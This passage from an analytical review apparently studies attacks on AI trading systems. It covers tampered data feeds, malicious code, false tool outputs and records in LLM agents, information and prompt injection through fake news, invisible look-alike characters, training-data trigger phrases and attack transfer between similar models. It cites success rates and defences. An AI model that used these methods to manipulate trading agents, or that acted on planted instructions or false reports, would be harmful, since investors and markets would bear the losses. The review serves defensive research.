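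Comparing several feeds looks more promising, because the trader doesn't need to know what an attack looks like. The trader buys the same data from several brokers and discards prices that don't match. Nehemya and colleagues propose this without testing it, and they warn that the extra data costs money and that uncompromised feeds can differ because of technical faults or timing. Timing differences matter most to the fastest traders. Someone who trades on one-minute prices could wait a moment and check whether the feeds match for the minute that just ended. The method fails if all the brokers get their data from the same compromised supplier. Regulators can make the same comparison afterwards, when speed no longer matters.

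LLM trading agents also need such checks for text, but Wang and Saxena found that none of 15 academic designs both records where information came from and confirms it with another source before trading on it.

### Malicious code in the forecasting software

An attacker can also plant code in the software that runs the model. *Targeted Manipulation* (Luszczynski, 2025), an undergraduate research project at the University of Toronto, assumes an attacker who has done this and knows the model completely. The malicious code alters the price history just before the model reads it.

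The target was N-HiTS, a neural network that analyses a series at several time scales. Luszczynski trained it on ten years of daily prices for 360 companies in the S&P 500 to forecast the next 20 days from the past 100. He then searched for changes to the input prices that tilt the whole forecast upwards or downwards. One version of the attack measures the tilt between the first and last forecast prices, and another measures it with the line that best fits all of them. Earlier attacks on such models mostly tried to maximise the forecast's error, which does not necessarily help an attacker who wants the victim to buy.

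When the attack could change each daily price by up to 2% of the stock's median price, the first version doubled the average slope of the forecast, from about 3.4 to 6.8 cents a day. Aimed downwards, it made the forecast almost flat. A limit of 0.5% still raised the slope by about 30%. A neural network that Luszczynski trained to recognise the altered histories was right only 52% to 56% of the time. (It caught 93% of the histories made by a second method, which generated entire price histories from scratch.)

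Relative to the price, these changes are about a hundred times larger than those in the broker study, and they affect closing prices that anyone can look up. The detector had to assess each price history without a second copy of the public record to compare it with. Such a comparison would expose the attack at once, unless the malicious code also interfered with it.

It is also unclear how good the forecasts were to begin with, because Luszczynski reports the average size of the errors rather than how often the model predicted the right direction. Saidd (2026), in *A Controlled Comparison of Deep Learning Architectures for Multi-Horizon Financial Forecasting*, tested nine architectures, including N-HiTS, on hourly data for currencies, cryptocurrencies and share indices. On average, the models predicted the direction correctly 50.08% of the time.

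An attacker whose code runs inside the forecasting software hardly needs an adversarial example, because the code could replace the forecast directly. The one advantage of altering the input is that an auditor who reruns the clean model on the saved input will get the same forecast and may blame the model. This advantage is lost if the auditor checks the saved prices against market prices.

Luszczynski sketches the malicious code but tests only the attack on the model, so the experiments don't show how easily anyone could plant the code. Users can detect whether an outsider has tampered with the released software by comparing its digital fingerprint with the one the developers published. But a dishonest developer can add the code before creating the fingerprint, and Luszczynski sees code review as the only clear protection against that.

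### False tools, instructions and records in an LLM trading agent

LLM trading agents depend on more software than a numerical forecaster. They call outside tools for prices and news, follow written instructions and keep files about their past trades. An attacker may be able to alter one of these without controlling the rest. *TradeTrap* (Yan, Mei and colleagues, 2025) tested such attacks one at a time. Its agents traded about 100 large Nasdaq stocks over historical data for October 2025, starting with $5,000 and paying no fees. In the adaptive agent, the language model chooses which tools to use and when, while the procedural agent always follows the same steps of analysis, decision and trading.

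| What the attacker altered | Adaptive agent's return, without and with the attack | Procedural agent's return, without and with the attack |
|---|---|---|
| News feed | 11.59% → 5.26% | not given → 5.83% |
| Written instructions | 7.81% → 0.89% | 0.91% → 0.57% |
| Stored trading history | 7.81% → 1.88% | 0.99% → −0.17% |
| Reported holdings | 7.81% → 9.83% | 0.91% → −61.02% |

The worst loss came from an attack that made the procedural agent's records always show that it owned a certain stock, so it kept selling shares it did not have. The simulation allowed short selling, in which a trader sells borrowed shares and loses money if the price rises. The price rose, and the account fell from $5,000 to about $1,930. The agent's positions averaged 6.5 times the value of its account, and a real broker's borrowing limits would probably have stopped it much sooner. The adaptive agent was given the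 opposite false information, that it owned none of a stock, and kept buying more. This raised its return because the stock went up, so return alone is a poor measure of whether an attack succeeded.

In another test, a compromised tool showed that Microsoft had fallen 61% and Apple 60% in a day. The adaptive agent bought both. The next day the tool showed prices back at normal levels, and the agent sold everything. On the third day the agent still listed nine Apple shares it had already sold, and did nothing. Yan and colleagues attribute this mistake to the rapid changes in the data, though agents can also lose track of their positions without an attack.

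The smaller differences in the table should be treated with caution, because they cover one month with one result for each condition, and LLM agents often decide differently when given the same information again. *AI Agent Observability in Finance* (Ren, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment that reran agents on identical inputs more than 4,700 times and found that the most advanced models repeated their decisions only 50% to 96% of the time. Oddly, the procedural agent also earned more with false news than it did in the other tests when it was not attacked.

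None of these attacks used an adversarial example, because plain false information was enough. An attacker who also controlled the brokerage account could skip the false information and place orders directly. The experiments are therefore most relevant to attackers who can edit an agent's files or replace one of its tools but can't trade from its account.

Ordinary bookkeeping should help a good deal against these attackers. In the test with false holdings, the true record of trades stayed intact in a separate file, and comparing the holdings with that record would have exposed the falsification. Trading firms normally check their books against their broker's records every day. Ren and colleagues found no study that tests this check on an LLM agent with corrupted records.

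Adding more agents is a less reliable safeguard. Some designs include a separate language model that acts as a risk manager and can veto trades. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment in which an attack on the risk manager's instructions reversed its decision on more than 95% of the days when an attack was possible. They also describe a design in which the agent can only propose a trade, and fixed software outside the model checks whether the trade is authorised. In a small test, this design blocked all 36 unauthorised actions, whereas an agent with the rules written into its instructions accepted 20 of them. The software check would not stop an authorised trade based on false prices.

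### Insiders and training data

Employees and suppliers may have any of these kinds of access without breaking in. An insider who can change the execution rules or raise a trading limit doesn't need an adversarial example to cause a bad trade, but might still use one to make the trade look like a model error. LLM agents could make that explanation easier to believe. As Ren and colleagues point out, the usual audit trail shows what an agent ordered but not why, and the agent's own explanation may be wrong. Many firms also use language models that the supplier hosts and updates, so the supplier can change a model after the firm has tested it.

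Cases in trading are hard to find. Cohen, Snow and Szpruch (2021), in *Black-box model risk in finance*, list ways machine learning in finance could fail, and separate failures that arise inside a firm from attacks by outsiders. Their financial examples are hypothetical. In one, someone changes a piece of shared software that a trading model relies on, and the resulting nonsensical values force the firm to stop trading. They base this on a 2016 incident in which a developer deleted a tiny piece of widely used code and broke many other programs.

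Another of their examples is data poisoning, in which an attacker contaminates the social media posts that a model learns from to judge the market's mood. Past share prices would be harder to poison because many independent copies exist. *SoK* (2026), a survey of security in AI agents that make payments and trades, describes a more targeted version, in which an attacker who can influence the data used to adapt a language model to finance could teach it to buy a particular cryptocurrency whenever a certain phrase appears.

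Such a hidden trigger serves the same purpose as an adversarial example, but the attacker plants the weakness during training instead of searching a finished model for one. To cause a trade at a chosen moment, the attacker still has to get the trigger phrase into something the agent reads, and the easiest way may be to publish it.

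## Access through news and social media posts

An attacker can reach a model that reads news or social media by publishing where the model gets its input, whereas altering a data feed requires breaking into someone's systems. Anyone with a free account can post a false claim about a company, and if a trading agent collects posts about that company, the claim becomes part of its input.

Information injection means planting false content in the news or posts that an agent treats as evidence, whereas prompt injection plants instructions.

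### Hoaxes that moved real prices

Hoaxers planted false news to deceive human readers long before LLM trading agents existed. In August 2000 Mark Jakob emailed a fake Emulex press release to Internet Wire, a distribution service where he had once worked. It reported a resignation, a cut in earnings and an official investigation, and several news organisations republished it. The SEC's *Defendant in Emulex Hoax Sentenced* (2001) records that the share price fell 59% in 16 minutes, from $103.94 to $43. Nasdaq halted trading, the hoax came to light, and the stock closed at $105.75. Despite the recovery, the SEC's *Litigation Release No. 16857* (2001) puts investors' losses at $110 million and Jakob's profit at more than $240,000. He went to prison for 44 months.

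On 23 April 2013, hackers took over the Twitter account of the Associated Press (AP) and falsely reported explosions at the White House. Share prices fell for two minutes and began to climb once the AP disowned the tweet, according to the Press Herald. The Week puts the fall in the S&P 500 at 0.9%, or $136 billion.

Observers disagreed about what part algorithms played. News services were already converting articles into sentiment scores for trading programs, and one supplier had offered tweets in a similar form since 2009. But Eric Hunsader, who ran the market research firm Nanex, told Fortune (2013) that the first high-frequency traders reacted 15 seconds after the tweet. Most programs respond within milliseconds, so he thought people had traded first and programs had then joined the selling. The delay is reasonable evidence that the fastest programs didn't start the selling, though a slower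 program that scanned tweets might also have needed 15 seconds. The Conversation described the cause as unclear, while a commentator quoted in The Week blamed high-frequency trading for the whole episode.

The Eli Lilly hoax is weaker evidence than its fame suggests. In November 2022, pranksters paid $8 for a Twitter account with a verification mark, as Fortune (2022) reports, and used it to announce in the drug company's name that insulin was free. Pharma Manufacturing's *Eli Lilly gets caught up in Twitter mess* says the tweet appeared at about 1:30 p.m. and the stock fell 4.5% the next day, a Friday. By then the company had corrected the claim. Two other insulin makers also fell that Friday, Novo Nordisk by 3.5% and Sanofi by 3.4%, according to Tech Newsday's *Eli Lilly's stock falls after fake blue-check tweet* (2022). Eli Lilly therefore fell about one percentage point more than its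 rivals, a gap that would understate the tweet's effect if it also hurt them by drawing attention to insulin prices.

In May 2023 a fake picture of an explosion near the Pentagon, apparently made with AI, spread on Twitter, and American shares dipped briefly before officials denied the story.

None of these hoaxers needed to know anything about a forecasting model. Three of the hoaxes looked credible because one went out through a press release service, another came from the AP's hacked account, and the Eli Lilly one came from an account with a verification mark that the pranksters had bought for $8.

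### One changed word in a tweet

Early research placed adversarial examples in social media posts. In *A Word is Worth A Thousand Dollars*, Xie, Wang and colleagues (2022) attacked three neural networks that predicted whether a stock would rise or fall from tweets and past prices. Their data covered 88 stocks from 2014 to 2016. The attacker cannot edit other people's tweets, so the attack adds one new tweet that copies an existing one but replaces a single word with a near-synonym.

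The added tweet reversed 12% to 20% of the models' correct predictions. Tweets with a randomly chosen change reversed 5% to 12%, so choosing the word carefully accounted for only part of the effect. Replacing the original tweet, which requires stronger access, worked much better than adding one. In a trading simulation lasting about two years, an investor who started with $10,000 lost money even without the attack, and lost an extra $3,200 with it.

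The attack by Xie and colleagues required no access beyond posting, but it did require detailed knowledge of the victim models, because they used the models' internals to search for the best word. They left black-box attacks to later work.

### Headlines with invisible changes

*Adversarial News and Lost Profits* (Rizvani, Apruzzese and Laskov, 2026) studies a complete trading system rather than predictions alone. Each day, a neural network forecasts the prices of ten large American stocks. A language model identifies which company each headline is about and whether the news is good or bad, and the system trades on a combination of both signals.

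The attacker changes headlines in ways that people cannot see. One attack replaces letters in the company's name with identical-looking letters from another alphabet, so that the model no longer connects the headline with the company. The other adds negative words that are in the web page's code but hidden from readers. Both attacks corrupt the model's evidence without giving it instructions.

Without an attack, the system earned 19.2% on $1 million over 14 months. The researchers then reran the whole period once for every stock and day, each time attacking only that stock's headlines on that day. The look-alike letters lowered the final return by an average of 3.7 percentage points, and the hidden words by 3.2. The study's most prominent figure, a loss of 17.7 points, is the worst single case, an attack on Tesla's headlines on 28 February 2024. The researchers describe this as a loss of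 annual return, but the simulation covers 14 months. Attacking Nvidia's headlines a day later would have raised the return by 4.6 points.

One changed trade can have such large effects because it alters the money available for every later trade. So if the undisturbed run did unusually well by luck, almost any disturbance would tend to lower the result, and part of the average loss may reflect that luck.

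The effect of the attack depended heavily on the language model. The look-alike letters changed the return by an average of 4.5 points, up or down, with FinBERT, a small model trained on financial text, and by 0.5 points with o3, a reasoning model from OpenAI. A simple filter that converted the foreign letters back defeated the attack and took less than a tenth of a second per headline, though Rizvani and colleagues warn that it would miss other look-alike characters.

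This attacker needs more than a public account because the system reads published headlines. The attacker must write for a source the system uses, intercept headlines before they reach it, or compromise the news supplier. In a survey of 27 finance professionals, 24 thought it at least somewhat realistic that manipulated news could cause an AI system to make a wrong trade. The question covered malicious news of any kind, so the answers are weak evidence about attacks that use invisible letters.

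### An attacker who can only post

Wang and Saxena (2026), in *Fake News, Real Crashes*, assume an attacker who can only publish text on public channels. The attacker doesn't know the agent's model or instructions, has no access to its software and has no money to trade with. The attacker writes the false items in advance, in ordinary sentences that anyone can read, without testing them on the victim.

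The main agent makes each decision with a single call to GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024. It receives daily prices, technical indicators (statistics that traders calculate from past prices), its current position, its available cash and some news, then decides whether to buy, sell or hold and how many shares to trade. The researchers recorded its decision for each of 15 American stocks, then added one planted item to the news and checked whether the action or the number of shares changed. The main comparison covers 3,750 decisions with false information and 3,000 with planted instructions, and further tests bring the total to about 10,000.

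| What the attacker planted | Decisions changed |
|---|---|
| False report of a specific event | 79.1% |
| Invented technical indicators | 64.8% |
| One claim attributed to several sources | 61.6% |
| One-sided selection of evidence | 52.5% |
| Vague claim about the market's mood | 50.7% |
| **All false information** | **61.7%** |
| Instruction claiming authority over the agent | 22.8% |
| Instruction to behave differently | 16.9% |
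| Instruction to bypass the agent's limits | 8.9% |
| Instruction about the agent's tools | 6.7% |
| **All planted instructions** | **13.8%** |

Two false reports about executives changed the decision on all 15 stocks every time. Random variation does not explain the results, because the agent made the same decision in all 150 repeats without an attack. The comparison slightly understates the success of planted instructions, because it includes attempts to make the agent misuse tools, and the agent has none. Without those attempts, the success rate of planted instructions rises to 16%.

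The attacker could usually choose the direction of the trade too. In a separate test with 22 kinds of false event, 87% of the successful attacks produced the purchase or sale that the attacker intended. Most of the others cancelled a planned purchase without causing a sale.

### Why false evidence works better than instructions

Wang and Saxena attribute the gap to the instructions the agent's owner has given it. An owner might tell an agent to follow price trends and react to important news. A planted instruction to ignore those rules conflicts with them, and the model usually follows the owner's rules. A false report doesn't conflict with the rules because it looks like the important news the agent was told to react to, so an agent that sells because of it is following its instructions correctly.

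The same family of planted instructions has succeeded at least 90% of the time against general-purpose language models, which supports the idea that a fixed trading goal offers some protection. But the protection is uneven, since planted instructions never changed the decision for four of the stocks but did so more than half the time for two others.

False reports also depended on how credible they looked. In a small test, removing the attribution to a source from one successful report cut its success rate from 100% to 0%, although the claim stayed the same. The model seems to have responded to the usual signs of reliable news without being able to check them. (It did check which company a report was about. False news written for one company changed decisions about another only 7% of the time.)

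### The agent's position, its model and its colleagues

The effect of a false item depended on what the agent was about to do. Invented indicators changed 91% of decisions when the agent had planned to do nothing, but only 12% when it had planned to buy, because the real indicators already favored buying. False reports of events worked in both situations. After the agent had bought a stock, no attack changed its decision. This is poor evidence of robustness, since the agent was already planning to sell and bad news would only have confirmed that plan.

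The owner's risk setting also mattered. Across five stocks, a selection of false events changed 70% of an agent's decisions on its aggressive setting and 28% on its conservative one.

A larger model helped only partly. The next table shows five of the strongest attacks on five stocks. Two are false reports of events, so they count double in the last column.

| Model | False event | Market mood | Invented indicators | Several sources | All five attacks |
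|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 100% | 53% | 20% | 53% | 65% |
| GPT-4o | 93% | 33% | 0% | 0% | 44% |
| GPT-5 | 43% | 40% | 60% | 40% | 45% |

GPT-4o could compare the invented indicators with the real ones it was given, but it had nothing to check a false report against. GPT-5 was less susceptible than GPT-4o to false reports but, surprisingly, more susceptible to invented indicators. The test covered only five stocks, so differences between individual results may not mean much.

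All these tests labelled the planted item as adversarial, which no real attacker would do. The label can make a model look safer than it is. In another test, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 ignored every labelled item, but changed 46% of its decisions when the same items appeared as ordinary headlines at the top of the news. Three other models changed 60% to 72% of their decisions without the label. GPT-5 is more than a year old, and the study does not show how the strongest current models would behave.

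Wang and Saxena also tested systems that split the work among several agents, using eight stocks and one attack of each type. In the most robust system, three analysts examine the company's business, its price indicators and market sentiment. A fourth agent combines their reports, and a fifth decides on the trade. Attacks changed 9% of this system's decisions, compared with 75% for a single agent and 28% for a simple chain of news analyst, risk evaluator and trader.

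Debate gave almost no protection. When three analysts exchanged views over two rounds before the trader decided, attacks changed 74% of decisions. The false claim spread from one analyst to the others, and the trader took their agreement as confirmation. In the robust arrangement, the claim also reached the intermediate reports every time, but the trader received a cautious summary and usually did nothing.

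That caution may also lead the robust group to ignore genuine news, which would make its resistance to false reports of little use. On ordinary news, the group chose to trade in only one of the eight stocks. The single agent did the same, so the group was not simply less active. But the test does not show whether the group would act on a genuine report of a major event.

### What the 62% measures

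The success rate counts any change of decision, including a cancelled purchase. It also measures sensitivity to news, which owners partly want. An agent that treated every report in its news feed as true would change its decision after most reports of a major event, true or false. The natural comparison would be with genuine reports of similar importance. Wang and Saxena accept that their test cannot separate the effect of false content from the effect of adding a block of text.

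The evidence is also narrower than it looks, because the main comparison uses a single trading day and its 6,750 attacked decisions are variations on 15 situations. The pattern holds in other tests that use other days. The researchers insert the false item directly into the agent's news, so they assume that a post from an unknown account would get there. Adding 240 other headlines did not weaken the attack on the three stocks tested, although none of those headlines contradicted the false claim.

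The agent also had no tools, so it could not have searched for a second report even if the model had flagged the first as suspicious. Many of the agents that retail customers now connect to brokers can search the web, which might protect them or might lead them to more copies of the same hoax.

Changed decisions did not always cost the victim money. The researchers replayed two months of prices for six stocks, giving the agent $10,000 in cash and $10,000 in credit. Each false piece of good news led it to buy about $16,000 of stock. A sustained campaign of false good news left the average account $1,309 better off than it would have been without the attack, mostly because one stock rose strongly. A campaign of false bad news left it $309 worse off. The attacker controlled what the agent bought and sold, but the agent's gains and losses depended on how prices then moved. Researchers have begun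 to study in simulated markets whether many such agents could move prices together.

### Stricter tests give lower success rates

In *Poisoning Agentic Alpha*, Na, Wang and colleagues (2026) count an attack as successful only if it changes the system's decision to the action the attacker wanted, and they exclude days on which the system would have chosen that action anyway. Their system consists of analyst, researcher, trader and risk manager agents running on GPT-4.1 or the smaller GPT-4.1-mini. It traded bitcoin and four large technology and car stocks over 61 days in early 2026.

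When the attacker replaced a tenth of the news articles with false ones, 22% of attacks aimed at a sale and 19% of those aimed at a purchase succeeded. Attacks that planted instructions in a tenth of the social media posts succeeded slightly more often, at 30% and 24%, but the differences are small enough to be due to chance. This study therefore did not find the large gap between the effects of false evidence and instructions that Wang and Saxena found. However, the two attacks entered through different analysts, which may also have affected the results. For now, the claim that trading agents resist instructions but act on false evidence is based mainly on results from one simple agent.

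The number of agents probably explains much of the difference in success rates. The 19% to 22% for false news is not far from the 28% that Wang and Saxena measured for their chain of three agents. Na and colleagues also tested a single agent, and attacks aimed at a purchase succeeded 70% of the time, compared with 29% to 48% for four arrangements of several agents. These figures include one attack that alters an agent's instructions from inside. Raising the share of false articles to 80% brought the success rate for purchases to only 31%.

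When three analysts decided by majority vote, false news produced a sale less than 1% of the time but a purchase 44% of the time. Voting protects the system only if the honest analysts agree with each other. Because the analysts leaned towards buying, one of the two honest ones often favoured a purchase already, and the misled analyst completed the majority.

The financial results were again loosely related to the success rates. A single attempt with false news raised the final value of a $100,000 portfolio by an average of $4, but sustained false news eliminated almost all of the voting system's 12-point lead over holding the same assets.

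In *AutoRedTrader*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) report a success rate of 26.67% for automatically generated misinformation. Like Wang and Saxena, they count any changed decision as a success. Their test covers 60 days of bitcoin trading in 2023, so the rate corresponds to 16 changed decisions. The best of three rival methods changed 13. Some of these changes may be ordinary variation between runs.

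The attacker in this study also has much more access than someone who can only post. The attack program gets feedback on which earlier items changed the agent's decisions, and it can edit the agent's own instructions to encourage biases such as overconfidence. Without those edits, the program changed 14 decisions. The agent returned 22.3% under this attack and 23.5% with no attack, while the rival attacks raised its return to between 40% and 53%. Luck evidently affects returns over 60 days more than the accuracy of the news does.

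### Checking the source and finding a second one

A filter that examines only a news item's wording can do little against a well-written false report, because a true report could use the same words. Wang and Saxena argue that such a filter can catch more false reports only by blocking more genuine ones. Useful defences therefore need information from outside the text.

One option is to check who published the claim. This would have exposed the fake Eli Lilly account, since the real company used a different one, but it would have failed against the AP hack, which used a genuine account. A stricter version lets an agent act only on statements that the company has formally signed, such as an official filing. A signature proves where a statement came from but not that it is true, and most early reports of real events would lack one. The simplest version is to exclude unreliable channels. In 2013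 one news-feed supplier told the Press Herald that it left out Twitter because tweets contained too much noise and too little context.

Corroboration means waiting for a second source before trading. It would have worked well against the AP hack, because other reporters at the White House would have noticed an explosion. But the sources have to be independent. In the Emulex case, several news organisations repeated the same fake press release, so a program that counted outlets would have treated it as corroborated.

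An agent can also compare the news with recent prices. When Liu and colleagues gave their agent a summary of bitcoin's price history, the number of changed decisions fell from 16 to 11. This check becomes less reliable if other traders believe the hoax, because the falling price then appears to confirm it.

All of this takes time. Wang and Saxena chose a small, fast model for their main agent because news loses its trading value within seconds or minutes. Yet that agent works from daily prices and makes one decision a day, so it would lose little by waiting. The AP disowned the false tweet within minutes, and the Emulex hoax was exposed the same day. Traders who compete on speed cannot wait, and for them a limit on the size of any trade based on unconfirmed news may be more practical. Wang and Saxena propose such a limit but do not test it. It would also reduce the profit from genuine news,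 so its value depends on how often the agent encounters a hoax.

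## What the attacker must know about the target models

Anyone can post a false headline without knowing which model will process it. Misleading a numerical forecaster with small changes to its inputs is harder, because few such changes work. With hundreds of inputs, a random change is almost certain to fail, so the attacker needs either the model itself or a good substitute for it.

### Four levels of knowledge

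An attacker with full knowledge has the model's design, its weights and the code that prepares its inputs, and can calculate how each input affects the forecast. Insiders and intruders might obtain this knowledge, and anyone might if the firm uses a publicly released model.

An attacker with query access can submit inputs and see the outputs. The attacker can learn which way to push each input by changing one at a time and watching the forecast, but this takes many queries. Anyone can pay to query a commercial language model, but trading firms do not offer access to their models. An outsider would have to place real orders and then guess which of the anonymous trades that followed were the firm's. A dishonest broker is better placed, because it can alter the prices one customer sees and watch what that customer orders.

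An attacker who knows only the target model's inputs or training data can train a surrogate on them and craft perturbations that may transfer to the target. The transfer tests on order-book models and altered feeds assumed this level of knowledge, since the surrogate and target used the same inputs. An attacker with only public information must also guess which inputs the firm's model uses.

Trading firms guard their models closely, so an outsider usually has little more than public information. Zeng and colleagues list surrogate attacks as a way to target proprietary systems such as trading agents. How realistic such attacks are depends on why perturbations transfer between models.

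### Why perturbations transfer

The best-known explanation of why one perturbation can mislead several models comes from Ilyas, Santurkar and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features*. They argue that training data contain patterns that help predict the right answer but can be reversed by a tiny change to the input. A model trained for accuracy uses any pattern that helps, however fragile. Two models trained on similar data tend to find the same fragile patterns, so a perturbation that reverses those patterns misleads both.

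The main evidence in "Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Features" is an experiment with pictures of ten kinds of object. The researchers chose a wrong label at random for each training picture, such as "cat" for a dog, and altered the picture slightly so that a trained network gave it that label. To a person, the new data looked simply mislabelled. A fresh network trained only on these pictures and their wrong labels recognised 63% of ordinary test pictures, compared with 10% for guessing and 95% for a network trained on the original data. The tiny changes must therefore have contained information that is valid for real pictures.

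Ilyas and colleagues then trained five kinds of network on similar data. The original network's perturbations most often fooled the kinds that learned most from this data, as the explanation predicts. Ilyas and colleagues accept that adversarial examples can have other causes, and cite a researcher who built some that exploit no useful pattern and do not transfer.

Neural networks often store more concepts than they have room to keep apart, so a change aimed at one concept also shifts others. *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition* (Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues, 2025) examines how this overlap lets attacks transfer between networks. In small artificial networks, the share of perturbations that transferred rose from 5% to 98% as the networks' internal arrangements became more alike. This shows that overlapping concepts are enough to cause transfer,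 but not that they are the usual cause in large models.

Different attacks seem to exploit different kinds of similarity. *What Makes Adversarial Examples Transfer Across Deepfake Detectors?* (2026) reports that, for one attack, transfer depended more on whether two detectors shared an underlying network. For another, it depended more on shared pretraining and training data. A firm therefore can't rule out transfer just because its network has an unusual design. (The study trained each detector only once, so some of the differences may be chance.)

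Attacks do not transfer reliably between models, however. *Shared Vulnerabilities in Robustness-Optimized Defenses* (2026) found weak transfer among ordinary image classifiers and stronger transfer among classifiers trained to resist adversarial examples. *Defense That Attacks* (2025) suggests that this is because such training makes different networks rely on the same meaningful parts of a picture. It also found strong transfer between some ordinary networks with closely related designs. If training against adversarial examples has the same effect on forecasters, an industry that adopted it might make each model harder to fool alone but easier to fool together with the others.

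It is unclear how well the image results apply to prices. Most patterns that predict prices are weak, and a small change can probably reverse many of them, which should help attacks transfer between models. But weak patterns are also hard to tell from noise, so models trained on different years or stocks may each learn chance patterns that the others don't.

### What makes a surrogate fail

The linear forecaster with 300 inputs shows how quickly a poor surrogate loses its value. Each weight is 0.4 or −0.4, and an attacker who knows them all can lower the score by 0.12 with changes of 0.001. Suppose instead that the attacker uses a surrogate that has the right sign for 75% of the weights. The attack then pushes 225 inputs the right way and 75 the wrong way, and the score falls by

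(225 − 75) × 0.4 × 0.001 = 0.06.

If half the inputs are also private, the attacker can change only the other 150, and the fall is 0.03. A surrogate with only half the signs right produces no fall on average.

Private data protect a firm because the attacker can neither train a model on them nor alter them. Preprocessing can also weaken an attack. A model that averages prices over five minutes will smooth away most of a distortion that lasts a second. A long forecast horizon has a similar effect, since a minute of odd orders barely changes the inputs of a model that predicts next month's price.

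A firm can also average the forecasts of several models. If a perturbation shifts only one of ten, the average moves a tenth as much. Averaging helps less if all ten learned from the same data. Frequent retraining makes an attacker's old surrogate less accurate, and Zeng and colleagues criticise general research on adversarial attacks for ignoring retraining. But an attacker can retrain the surrogate too, at least on the public data.

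An attacker has to guess which surrogate model will work well. *On the Trade-Off Between Transparency and Security in Adversarial Machine Learning* (2025) ranked 68 hardened image models by how well they resisted direct attack, and found that the ranking did not predict which ones made good surrogates.

Research on time series has begun to test whether attacks transfer between models. *Temporally Unified Adversarial Perturbations for Time Series Forecasting* (2026) built perturbations on each of four forecasters in turn and measured how much they increased the errors of the other three. Its new method increased the errors nearly twice as much as the next best method, so transfer depends on the attack as well as on the models. *GENADA* (2026) trains a separate network to produce transferable perturbations against models that sort time series into two classes. A model that resists transferred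 attacks from a standard method may therefore still be vulnerable to attacks from a better one.

### Forecasting models that anyone can download

Secrecy offers little protection to a firm that uses a public model, because an attacker can download the same weights. For example, developers train time-series foundation models on data from many fields and then release them so that users can forecast a new series without further training.

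Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Are Time-Series Foundation Models Deployment-Ready?*, attacked six time-series foundation models. Their threat models vary the attacker's goal, knowledge and limits. In the main tests, the attacker could alter from a quarter to all of the 128 past values the model read. The limit on each change ranged from 0.25 to 1 times the variance of the series. For a price with a standard deviation of $1, that means 25 cents to $1, so the largest changes were as big as the price's typical swings, which is too big to call "minimal", as the study does.

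The table shows how much the forecasting error grew, averaged over these limits and eight data sets.

| Model | Increase in error, full internals | Increase in error, queries only |
|---|---|---|
| TimesFM | 3,305% | 224% |
| Moirai | 92% | 40% |
| UniTS | 47% | 7% |
| TimeMoE | 31% | 77% |
| TabPFN-TS | – | 135% |
| Chronos | – | 43% |

TimesFM is an outlier, and the percentages can exaggerate the harm when a model's original error is very small. The full-knowledge (white-box) attack harmed TimeMoE less than the query-only attack did, even though an attacker who has the internals can also make queries and should never do worse. Zhang and colleagues suspect that TimeMoE's structure disrupts the calculation that the full-knowledge attack relies on. A model can therefore look robust in a white-box test because the test used the wrong attack.

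The models' forecasts were most sensitive to changes in the most recent values, which helps an attacker on an exchange, who cannot change older ones. Giving the models a longer history improved their ordinary forecasts but made some attacks much more damaging.

The eight data sets cover subjects such as traffic, electricity, weather and births, and none contains market prices. In the main experiments, the attacker has full access to the target model or can query it, rather than relying on a surrogate, so the results apply to a firm that uses a released model unchanged. Adapting the model to private data might protect the firm, but the study of deepfake detectors found that shared pretraining was strongly associated with attack transfer even among detectors that had been trained further.

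No published study appears to have tested whether an attack transfers to a model that a trading firm uses. The order-book, data-feed and foundation-model experiments used target models that the researchers had trained or downloaded. Wang and Saxena point out that outsiders cannot audit the systems of quantitative hedge funds. A firm could run the test on its own models, but it would have little reason to publish the result.

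### How alike are language models?

An attack on one firm has to transfer to only one model. To move a whole market, an attacker would probably have to mislead many firms at once, so it matters how similar their models are. Researchers have measured this similarity mostly for language models, which are easy to obtain.

Wang and Saxena cite a comparison of more than 350 language models by Kim and colleagues. On one leaderboard, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. Each question had four options, so random errors would match a third of the time. Larger and more accurate models made more similar errors, even when they came from different companies. Wang and Saxena also cite a study by McClellan in which the stock-price predictions of eight language models tended to move together.

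The most striking figure comes from Begin, Gho and colleagues (2026), in *Preference Optimization Drives Monoculture in LLM Prediction Markets*, who found that ten AI forecasters were worth only about 1.4 independent ones. They measured how often the forecasters were wrong on the same questions. The correlation ρ is 0 if the errors are unrelated and 1 if they always coincide, and the effective number of independent forecasters among N is

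N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ).

With ten forecasters and a correlation of ρ = 0.70, this gives 10 / 7.3 ≈ 1.4. Adding more forecasters barely helps, because the result cannot exceed 1/ρ. In the experiment, forty agents were about as useful as five.

These forecasters were ten copies of one small model, Meta's Llama 3.1 8B, which chose between a true and a false answer to general questions. Copies of one model were likely to agree, and the questions targeted common misconceptions, which probably raised the correlation further. When Begin and colleagues compared four small models from different developers, the correlation fell to 0.40, which made ten forecasters worth about 2.2 independent ones. The lower correlation is more relevant to a market in which firms choose their own models, although it also comes from general questions rather than trades.

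Part of the similarity seems to come from the training that makes models more helpful. Begin and colleagues compared models before and after preference optimisation, which trains them to favour the kinds of answer that people or other models rated highly. The correlation rose from 0.56 to 0.80 in a small model and from 0.47 to 0.75 in one almost nine times larger.

Ross, So and colleagues (2026) measured similarity in trading decisions in *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*. They gave seven language models 64 market situations and recorded what each would trade. They then removed the part of each decision explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, and compared what was left. Pairs of more capable models were more alike, but whether a pair came from the same company made no clear difference. By their figures, averaging any number of such models would at best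 halve the variance of what was left, so even a very large group would reduce it only about as much as two independent traders would.

The remainder also includes sensible reactions to price trends and analysts' views. Capable models may resemble each other partly because they interpret this information correctly. The 21 pairs come from only seven models, so they provide weaker statistical evidence than 21 independent observations would.

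Ross and colleagues next put language models into a simulated market for one asset, alongside traders who bought and sold at random. Normally, the more language models there were, the closer the price stayed to the asset's true value. In another version, every model received eight comments in each round, all claiming that the displayed value was 25–30% too high. When language models made up the whole market, the average pricing error was five to seven times its level with random traders alone. The share of orders that pushed the price toward the true value fell from 100% to between 42% and 68%, and the most capable of the three models tested did worst.

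The test's design partly caused the mispricing, because each market contained copies of a single model and every copy saw the same comments. The comments also included instructions to trade on the lower value, so the test mixes information injection with prompt injection. It shows what could happen if traders were this similar and read the same false news, but it doesn't measure how similar real traders are.

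### One attack on ten firms

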